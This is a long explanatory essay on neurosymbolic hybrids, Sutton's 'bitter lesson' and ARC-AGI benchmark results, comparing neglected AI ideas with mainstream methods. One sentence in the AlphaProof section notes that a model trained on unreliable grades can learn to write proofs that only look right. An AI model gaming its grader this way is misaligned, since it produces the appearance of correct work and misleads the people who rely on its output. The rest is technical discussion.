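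JEPAs have reached stage 2, since V-JEPA 2 has an encoder with over a billion parameters and has had modest results on real robots. LeCun also counts DINO, Meta's family of image encoders, as a JEPA because it too relies on a slowly updated copy of its encoder. Hundreds of groups use the latest version of DINO, so by his definition the image half of the idea has reached stage 3. No widely used system plans its actions with a JEPA.

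## Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems

A symbolic system is a program that works with explicit statements and rules. A chess program's rules for legal moves, a family-tree database and an ordinary Python script are all symbolic. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system joins such a program to a neural network. A hybrid can start with knowledge that people have already written down, whereas a JEPA has to learn about the world from recordings.

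Symbolic methods were an early leader in AI, but neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s. Their weak point was that people had to write down the knowledge by hand. In 1984 Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to record common sense in a logical language. It now holds more than 25 million statements, such as "a daughter is a child", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a well-known argument for hybrids, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that most people who have heard of Cyc consider it a failure. He wants to keep the rules but have the system learn most of its knowledge.

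### From KBANN to Marcus's manifesto

In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990) used an early hybrid called KBANN to find splice junctions, the points in a gene where the cell cuts out a stretch it does not need. Biologists had rules for spotting these points, but the rules were only roughly correct. KBANN made each rule into a neuron. For a rule such as "X if A and B", it could give A and B a weight of 4 each and set the neuron's threshold at 6. The neuron switches on when both are present (a sum of 8) but not when only one is (a sum of 4). Backpropagation then adjusted the weights using real DNA sequences, which corrected mistakes in the biologists' rules.

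Marcus admits that the hybrids of the 1990s "never got much traction", and suggests that the neural networks of the time may have been too weak. He bases his argument for trying again on variables. In the formula y = x + 2, x can stand for any number, so a program that uses the formula works on numbers it has never been given before. A network that learns from examples may not extend the pattern this way. Marcus describes a small network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, all of them even, so the last digit is always 0. A person sees the rule at once and copies 1111 correctly, but the network outputs 1110 because its last output neuron has only learned to produce 0.

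He found similar failures in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Much larger models now answer such questions easily, which weakens this part of his evidence. The argument that hybrids need less training data has held up better. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to answer questions such as whether one object is behind another with 99% accuracy. Her hybrid, in which a network recognises the objects and a program reasons about their relations, needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth.

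### Kautz's taxonomy

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted hybrid designs into six types in a 2020 lecture, which he published as *The Third AI Summer* in 2022. The names and some of the examples below are simplified.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Symbols go in and symbols come out | A language model |
| Program that calls a network | A symbolic search uses a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, which searches a tree of Go moves and uses networks to judge positions |
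| Pipeline | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a program reasons about them | DeepProbLog |
| Symbolic training data | A program produces the examples from which a network learns | A network trained on integrals that software generated |
| Rules inside the network | Rules set the network's structure or part of its loss | KBANN, Logic Tensor Networks |
| Network that calls a program | The network decides when to use a symbolic tool | A language model that runs Python |

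Logic Tensor Networks make logical rules part of the training loss. They give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. If a network rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "mammal", one common formula gives the rule "if cat, then mammal" a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to raise that value toward 1.

The practical difference between the types is whether the error passes back through the rules during training. In Logic Tensor Networks it does, so the logic shapes what the network learns. A language model that calls Python gets back only an answer, with no gradient, and Python itself never changes.

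### DeepProbLog and the cost of exact logic

DeepProbLog is a pipeline, but it lets the error through. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, tested it on pairs of MNIST digits for which the only label was their sum. It learns in four steps:

1. A programmer writes the rule that two images add up to Z if the first shows digit A, the second shows digit B, and A + B = Z.
2. A neural network gives each image a probability for each of the ten digits.
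3. The logic program finds every pair of digits that fits the labelled sum, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds up the results.
4. The program calculates how that total depends on each probability and hands the slopes to the network, which continues with ordinary backpropagation.

Suppose the label, which is the sum of the two digits, is 8. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second image 0.3 of being a 3 and 0.7 of being a 5. The digits can be 3 and 5 or 5 and 3, so the probability of the label is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The slope of this total is 0.7 with respect to the first image's probability of being a 3 and 0.3 with respect to its probability of being a 5, so training pushes the network towards reading that image as a 3, although nobody labelled it.

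DeepProbLog learned faster and more accurately than an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same pairs. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a longer paper from 2019, attributes this to DeepProbLog having to recognise only ten digits, while the ordinary network has to handle 100 combinations. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not attempt.

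Its digit reader had 44,000 parameters, and going further is hard mostly because of the logic. Two one-digit numbers have 100 possible readings, two four-digit numbers have 100 million, and two 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰. Methods that compile the logic avoid listing every reading, but nobody knows an efficient exact method for adding up such probabilities in general. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) compared several successors, with a 24-hour limit on each run. The table gives the percentage of sums that each system got right.

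| System | 4-digit numbers | 15-digit numbers | 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog (exact) | 92.7 | Out of time | Out of time |
| DeepSoftLog (exact) | 93.5 | 77.1 | Out of time |
| Scallop (approximate) | 92.3 | Out of time | Out of time |
| EXAL (approximate) | 91.8 | 73.3 | Out of time |
| DeepProofLog (exact) | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 |
| DeepProofLog (sampled) | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

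The falling scores are partly unavoidable, because a single misread digit makes the sum wrong. A network that reads single digits with 99.07% accuracy would get 15.4% of sums of two 100-digit numbers right.

The exact version of DeepProofLog treats a proof as a series of moves and reuses the results for situations that recur. This works very well for addition, where only the carry passes from one column to the next. Few problems outside arithmetic break up into such simple steps. For the others, DeepProofLog has to sample possible proofs, and the sampling version got none of the 100-digit sums right.

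Jiao and colleagues also tested the sampled version on predicting missing links in WN18RR, a database of relations between word meanings. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, it scored 0.834, compared with 0.833 for the purely neural method whose output it started from. On a smaller database of family relationships, where rules such as "an uncle is a parent's brother" hold without exception, adding the logic raised the score from 0.968 to 0.986.

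### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, keeps logic and learning apart. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a prover for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes the problem in a formal language for geometry.
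2. A deduction engine applies its fixed rules to the diagram until it can derive nothing new. If the goal is among the results, the proof is complete.
3. If not, a language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point or line.
4. The engine starts again with the larger diagram.

Suppose the goal is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine can't prove this from the triangle alone, the language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. A useless suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't introduce a false step, because the engine does all the deducing.

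Too few human proofs exist in formal language to train such a model, so the researchers generated their own. Software drew random diagrams, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the points needed to prove it. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not mention, that point became an example of a helpful addition. This produced 100 million training examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

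The table shows how many of 30 olympiad problems each method solved. The medallists' averages are from *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), which also reran a purely algebraic method that the Chinese mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu devised in 1978.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 |
| Deduction engine with hand-written hints | 18 |
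| Deduction engine with Wu's method | 21 |
| **AlphaGeometry** | **25** |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |
| *Average bronze, silver and gold medallist* | *19.3, 22.9, 25.9* |

AlphaGeometry's language model therefore added 11 problems to the engine's own score. Google DeepMind had reported 10 for Wu's method, the previous best, so the improvement to 25 looked larger than it was. A combination of two symbolic methods, with no learning, solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. *Newclid* (2024), an open replacement for the system, concentrates on the engine because the engine contributed more to the final score than the language model did.

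The symbolic half also limited the system. The 30 problems were ones that its formal language could express. Of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the original system solved 54% and its successor solved 84%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). The gain came partly from a stronger language model and partly from a formal language that could describe more of the problems.

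### AlphaProof, plain text and Lean

Geometry is unusual because an engine with a short list of rules can derive so much. For algebra and number theory, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. AlphaProof's network proposes steps, a search tries them, and a small program in Lean called the kernel accepts only those that follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Each accepted proof serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. AlphaProof trained this way on tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

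At the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some proofs took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

The symbolic part of AlphaProof does little of the reasoning and mainly checks proofs reliably. This is valuable in training because a model trained on unreliable grades can learn to write proofs that only look right.

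A year later, language models did better without such a checker during the contest. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. The start-up Harmonic also solved five problems that year, with proofs in Lean, so formal checking did not lead to a higher score.

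These results are the strongest evidence against the view that networks need built-in symbols to reason. An olympiad proof has to hold for every case, including numbers nobody has tried, and Marcus's copying network failed at this kind of generalisation. His defenders can reply that language models succeed unevenly, and that neither company has published exactly how it trained its model. The training may have used formal checking even though the contest entry did not.

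Another practical drawback of the gold-medal proofs was that mathematicians had to read them. Former medallists graded OpenAI's. That works for a few pages, but not for the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, reading it would take about 16 years. Lean made the proof believable, and mathematicians could confirm it in a day. The ideas came from Alpöge and Claude, although Lean's error messages can also help a model during its search by showing which step failed.

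Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural-number arithmetic, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can make a hard claim easy or a false claim true. Someone still has to check the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Translating natural language into formal logic has been the weak point of hybrids from the start. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to express an English question in Cyc's logical language. According to Scientific American, the result looked right but, among other mistakes, treated a date as the thing that touched a blue object. A reasoner given a wrong statement can reason validly from it and still reach a false conclusion. Learning from text and examples has since made models much better at writing formal languages.

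### Whether a model that runs Python is a hybrid

Most people now encounter symbolic tools through chatbots and coding agents. A model given the frog question can write "6 − 2 + 3" as a line of Python, run it, and report the answer, 7. Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic AI. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked, he pointed to its central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 if-then branch points, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He called Claude Code neurosymbolic, along with AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve, and claimed "massive vindication". In May, Marcus (2026) wrote on X that people would soon forget they had ever argued otherwise.

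Critics say this makes his prediction too easy to satisfy. He had made the same claim in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In a forum thread about the article, one commenter accused him of first claiming that language models were the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that they benefit from a code interpreter. Another argued that a tool is not part of the system that learns: "I don't consider myself to be symbolic, even though I also use python".

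What each side had said beforehand is on record:

- In 2015 Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly thought light needed in order to travel. He later said that European investment in hybrids would be a "huge mistake".
- In December 2019 Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. Bengio afterwards bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the symbol-like computation that people perform, by very different means from classical AI.
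- In February 2020 Marcus predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without symbols. He also said that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".
- Kautz, also in 2020, thought the most promising design was a network that calls a symbolic reasoner.
- In November 2025, with tools already common, Scientific American reprinted the Nature article, in which Sutton still called adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element "probably a mistake".

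Marcus's 2020 paper already counted Google Search, AlphaGo and an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube by following a standard algorithm as hybrids, so the charge that he changed his definition is unfair. But the same examples make the prediction that hybrids would matter a weak one, because it had already come true if the world's most popular search engine was a hybrid in 2020. Kautz's taxonomy is even broader, since its first type is an ordinary language model. Belle and Marcus themselves call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

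Marcus's claim about GPT-2 was bolder and has held up less well. Bengio's view fits the plain-text olympiad proofs better, although nobody has shown what happens inside the models that wrote them. Marcus had already allowed for this possibility in 2020, when he wrote that a successful network would be a victory for symbols too if it turned out to contain parts that work like variables and operations, and a defeat if it contained none. Researchers could in principle settle this by studying the models' internals, but the dispute would then be about how to describe networks and no longer about a missing ingredient.

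Removing one part at a time is a better test than arguing over the label. Without its engine, AlphaGeometry would prove nothing. Without the program around it, Claude could still write code for a user to run by hand, but this would be slower and leave more errors uncorrected. The program could not write code without a language model. A commenter on Marcus's post described the symbolic parts of Claude Code as a filter that cleans up after wasteful generation. The filter is useful, and Hinton's dismissal looks wrong if he meant it to cover tools like this. But better models account for most of coding agents' new abilities.

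Marcus says that only the first of the four steps in his 2020 paper has been achieved. The other three are large stores of abstract knowledge, reliable reasoning over them, and explicit models of the world. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, and most thought that matching human intelligence would require a lot of symbolic AI, according to Scientific American. The survey didn't establish whether they meant Marcus's three remaining steps or a language model with a Python interpreter.

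Hybrids that use logic in a network's training are at stage 1, with small networks and benchmarks. Provers that combine a large model with a formal checker, such as AlphaProof, are at stage 2. Networks paired with search or software tools are at stage 3, and are used in Google Search, the chess program Stockfish and the coding agents of every leading AI company. For language models, this is absorption, because developers added the tools without replacing the way the models learn.

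## The bitter lesson as an argument against waiting for neglected ideas

Designers of hybrid systems want to build some human knowledge into machines. The best-known argument against this is Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson". People who expect today's methods to reach general intelligence often cite it against anyone who thinks an old idea is missing. But Sutton himself thinks something is missing, so the essay does not fit that use.

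### Sutton's four examples

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit more computation win in the end, by a large margin. His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of it does best by adding knowledge of the problem, but within a few years far more computation becomes available. He gave four examples:

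- *Chess.* The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
- *Go.* The same thing happened about 20 years later, when search combined with learning from self-play overtook programs based on human knowledge of Go.
- *Speech recognition.* In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even less knowledge and even more computation.
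- *Vision.* Early researchers programmed computers to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Neural networks replaced all of this and kept only convolution and a few built-in invariances.

Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argued that because the real world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

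These are claims about the past, and Sutton chose the examples. He did not say how much computation any problem needs. He accepted that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thought they usually do in practice. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he called the lesson an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that may not hold for the next 70 years. Patel suggested that it could fail if AI systems become researchers. Hand-crafted solutions lose because computation grows much faster than the supply of researchers, but that supply would then grow with computation.

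### The step Sutton does not take

The argument against missing ingredients needs more than the essay provides. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. General methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.
2. Computation will keep getting cheaper.
3. The neglected ideas are attempts to build in human knowledge.
4. Large language models are a general method that exploits more computation.
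5. Language models need no new algorithm, because more computation will supply whatever they still lack.

Therefore nobody needs to wait for a neglected idea.

Sutton holds the first two claims. The third is true of only some of the nine ideas, and he partly accepts the fourth. He rejects the fifth, which does not follow from his essay. General methods can beat hand-built ones even if the general methods available in a given year are not good enough. Search was already an old technique when Go programs were still weak. They improved sharply after 2006, when researchers found a version of search that judges a position by playing out many random games. Sutton also mentions the need for a suitable method in his account of speech recognition, where computation helped once "a means was found to put it to good use".

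In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), language processing researcher Anna Rogers separates two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that methods based on computation have historically beaten methods based on human knowledge. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Only the hard reading includes the fifth premise, and Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously believe it.

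Without that premise, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that if today's systems lack an ingredient, it is more likely to be a better way of learning or searching than a hand-built model of objects or logic.

### Sorting the nine ideas

| Idea | What the designer decides in advance | Does the lesson count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Objects consist of parts with poses, and the parts form a tree | Yes, strongly |
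| Hybrids | Hand-written facts and rules in Cyc and KBANN, but only the rules of proof in AlphaProof | Yes for hand-written knowledge, no for search with a checker |
| Active inference | In AXIOM, the world consists of objects that move in simple ways; in the general theory, only the objective | Yes for AXIOM, no for the objective |
| JEPA | The network predicts in an abstract space, sometimes at several levels | Slightly |
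| Predictive coding | How errors spread through the network | No |
| Local learning rules | Which signals a connection may use | No |
| Spiking networks | The form of the signals | No |
| Neuroevolution | Very little, since it is a form of search | No |
| Continual learning | Very little, since it is a form of learning | No |

The bitter lesson applies most clearly to capsule networks, because Sutton's list of things not to build in includes space, objects and symmetries, and Hinton's design contains all three. AXIOM also fits the lesson, because its built-in assumptions gave it an early lead on simple games, while the networks without them improved with more experience.

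Sutton warns against building in the contents of minds, such as beliefs about objects. Predictive coding, local learning rules and spiking networks come from theories of the brain, and so could be said to build in what people believe about minds, but his warning doesn't cover them because they concern how a network learns or sends signals and carry no knowledge of the world.

A general method still has to make good use of computation, and several of the neglected ideas have not. Predictive coding and evolution strategies have generally needed much more computation than backpropagation for similar results, so backpropagation does better by Sutton's standard. These results count against the ideas, although the bitter lesson gives no reason to dismiss them in advance.

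### Sutton on language models

Supporters of scaling often treat language models as the lesson's greatest success. Sutton told Patel that these models clearly exploit massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be an example of what the lesson warns against, as hand-built chess programs are.

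He was more explicit in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example. They allowed an enormous increase in scale, but then the finite supply of human text began to hold them back. He also corrected the popular reading of his essay: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." His co-founder Javed called the lack of continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

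Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents this, but said it has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the human knowledge. The history of Go supports both men. AlphaGo learned from human games first and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, later surpassed it. For a forecast of when general AI will arrive, which method gets there first matters more than which method is eventually better.

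Sutton also told Patel that language models do not really predict what the world will do, so nothing that happens can surprise them. Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

### Brooks on hidden human work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that convolution is itself human knowledge, because it builds in the designer's knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture, collect the data and write the labels. He called it sleight of hand to move human work to these places and then say that the machine succeeded without it.

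He also wanted to count all the resources a solution uses. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

Developers have since removed some of the built-in structure. The vision transformer of 2020 replaced convolution with attention between patches of the image. According to Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, it outperformed convolutional networks once researchers trained it on more than 300 million images. This supports Sutton, since scale made the built-in assumption unnecessary. It also supports Brooks, since 300 million images is a lot of data for learning something a designer could have supplied in a line of mathematics.

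The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both men were right and proposed encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Physics offers the best candidates for such knowledge. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues designed networks for simulating the forces between particles and built in gauge invariance, an exact symmetry that these forces obey. They reported in 2020 that, in a simplified two-dimensional theory, their approach sampled some quantities orders of magnitude more efficiently than standard methods. Those standard methods involved no learning, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the symmetry. But because the symmetry is exact, more data will not show that building it in was a mistake.

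Even in science, building exact knowledge into a model is not always worthwhile. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had rotational symmetry built into its final stage. AlphaFold 3 dropped this in 2024 and learned from randomly rotated examples instead.

Brooks and Cranmer give good reasons to use built-in structure where data are scarce or the structure is certain. Neither reason applies very well to capsule networks, because images are plentiful and the parse tree is a guess about how they are structured.

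### Rogers on human data

Rogers argues that language models depend on human knowledge through their data. A chess program can generate as many games as needed, and the rules determine who won, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on their incentives. Synthetic text also depends on human knowledge, because the model that produces it learned from people. Some developers now select training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks, which reminds Rogers of the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

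This is a strong objection to the fourth premise, that language models are a general method, but a weaker one to Sutton's essay. The speech recognisers he praised also learned from human recordings. His objection was to researchers building their own understanding of a problem into their systems.

Rogers's contrast with games also holds for some skills and not others. A program can check a Lean proof or run a piece of code, so models can practise these skills with almost unlimited free feedback, as they could with Go, but no program can check whether a customer-service reply was tactful. Rogers warns that customers would suffer the consequences if a chatbot learned from real mistakes, which is also a practical problem for Sutton's alternative. If she is right, good human data is the scarce ingredient, and none of the nine ideas supplies it, although a system that learned from its own experience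 would need less of it.

### ARC-AGI and the limits of pretraining

François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new from very little data. Each puzzle, now called an ARC-AGI-1 task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

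| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Brute-force search over hand-written operations | about 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest result with test-time training | 53.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | The same model with a refinement program | 54 |
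| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Years of making such models bigger did not solve the benchmark, which is good evidence against the hard reading of the bitter lesson.

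The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came from a change of method. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, appeared in 2022. OpenAI later trained models to reason this way at length, and its o1 and o3 models made the breakthrough in late 2024. Language models did lack an ingredient, but language-model researchers found it themselves in about two years, through search and learning, the two methods Sutton named.

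### What Chollet predicted

In December 2024, after o3's success, Chollet predicted that the model might score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation. It scored 3.0%. Fourteen months after that result, Sol scored 92.5%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the early gains. Test-time training updates a network's weights on the few examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve, which is a brief, narrow form of continual learning. NVARC combined it with large numbers of synthetic puzzles. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Other entrants evolved populations of solutions, much as AlphaEvolve does. Old ideas therefore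 contributed to the gains on ARC-AGI-2, but as additions to networks trained by backpropagation.

Some of the gain may come from training on ARC puzzles. Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data were well represented in its training, by accident or by design, but could not say how much this helped.

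In that January 2026 report, they judged that AI needed only further engineering to score high on the first two versions. They thought solving the puzzles efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. They described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

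ARC-AGI-3, released that March, tests efficiency directly. The player is given a small game on a 64 by 64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline number of moves to the player's own, squared, so a player who takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. The best model result at release was 0.50%, according to figures the foundation revised in April. A model would get that score by completing only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times the baseline number of moves.

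The games' designers admit in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved the games. With OpenAI's context features, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That prediction failed within six months, but the broader prediction about paradigm-shifting innovation remains untested because the games do not measure it.

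### What the two scores for Astra imply

A harness is the program that shows the game to a model and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Sol also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised its score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

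OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this score and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for two months.

The remaining 37 points came without any change to Astra's weights. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 35.2% without it. A low benchmark score can reflect how the test handles memory, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks a basic ability. People who took the March scores as proof of a missing ingredient could not have known how much of the gap came from the test's handling of memory.

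The adapter's help also differs from the human knowledge that Sutton warned about, because keeping past reasoning and condensing a long record are general features, which OpenAI uses in its own products. Before release, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. This is a small-scale example of the bitter lesson, since the hand-made strategies worked where their designers' ideas happened to fit and did nothing elsewhere.

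Astra's play also bears on Sutton's claim that language models make no real predictions. Astra described each game's objects and rules, along with its planned moves, in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test with programming tools, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Sutton could reply that the weights stayed fixed and that the games are short. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and goals and do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. But Astra did learn the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, and then used those rules to plan.

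People are still far cheaper by Brooks's standard of total cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $18.

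## What the nine records have in common and where they differ

The nine ideas differ in how much human knowledge they build in, which is the criterion behind the bitter lesson. Their records show that they also differ in age, size and how far each still trails the standard method. Age is hard to settle because several of the ideas have more than one plausible starting date.

### Dates and sizes

The table below dates each idea by the publication, whether about brains or machines, that its researchers usually treat as the source of its central mechanism. Hebb's rule therefore dates from 1949. Predictive coding dates from Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of vision, although it became a general training method only in 2017.

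Some of the ideas are hard to date. The name JEPA dates from 2022, but its paired encoders go back to the Siamese network of 1993, and LeCun also applies the term to DINO, which first appeared in 2021. Continual learning is a problem with many proposed remedies, so its date is that of the 1989 experiment on catastrophic forgetting. Hybrids have no founding paper, so their date is 1990, the year of KBANN, an early example. An idea counts as revived if it returned and performed roughly as well as the methods then in use, on whatever task it attempted.

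Two papers from October 2026 test larger models. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained spiking models from scratch on web text, the largest with 2.4 billion parameters. At four smaller compute budgets, they also trained ordinary transformers on the same data. At 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the best spiking model had a loss of 3.06 and the best transformer 2.67, so the transformer typically gave the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability as the spiking model did.

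In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. All the predictors used the same frozen video encoder from Meta. To the team's knowledge, the largest is the biggest JEPA predictor so far.

| Idea | First proposed | Latest revival | Largest system so far | Gap to the standard method | Stage | Absorbed |
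|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | 2011 | 2017, on digits | ImageNet classifier (2019) | 60% against about 90% for the best networks | 1, barely 2 | Nothing |
| Predictive coding | 1999 | 2026 | 10-layer ImageNet network | 1.5 points on the same network | 2 | Nothing |
| Active inference | 2009 | 2025, on its designers' own games | AXIOM, up to 1.6 million parameters | Ahead in six of those ten games | 1 | Nothing |
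| Local learning rules | 1949 | 2026 | Language models of up to 500 million parameters | On ImageNet, 18 to 33 points if strictly local, 0.5 to 3 if close to backpropagation | 2 | Nothing in wide use |
| Spiking networks | 1997 | 2026, on images | 2.4 billion parameters from scratch, 76 billion by conversion | 0.39 in loss on text | 2 | Nothing |
| Neuroevolution | 1989 | 2025 | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Mixed in fine-tuning; about 180 times the GPU time in pretraining | 2, or 3 for program search | Program search, model merging |
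| Continual learning | 1989 | 2025 | 8 billion parameters, adapted | Unknown against a frozen model with notes | 2, or 3 for batch updates | Regular updates from user data |
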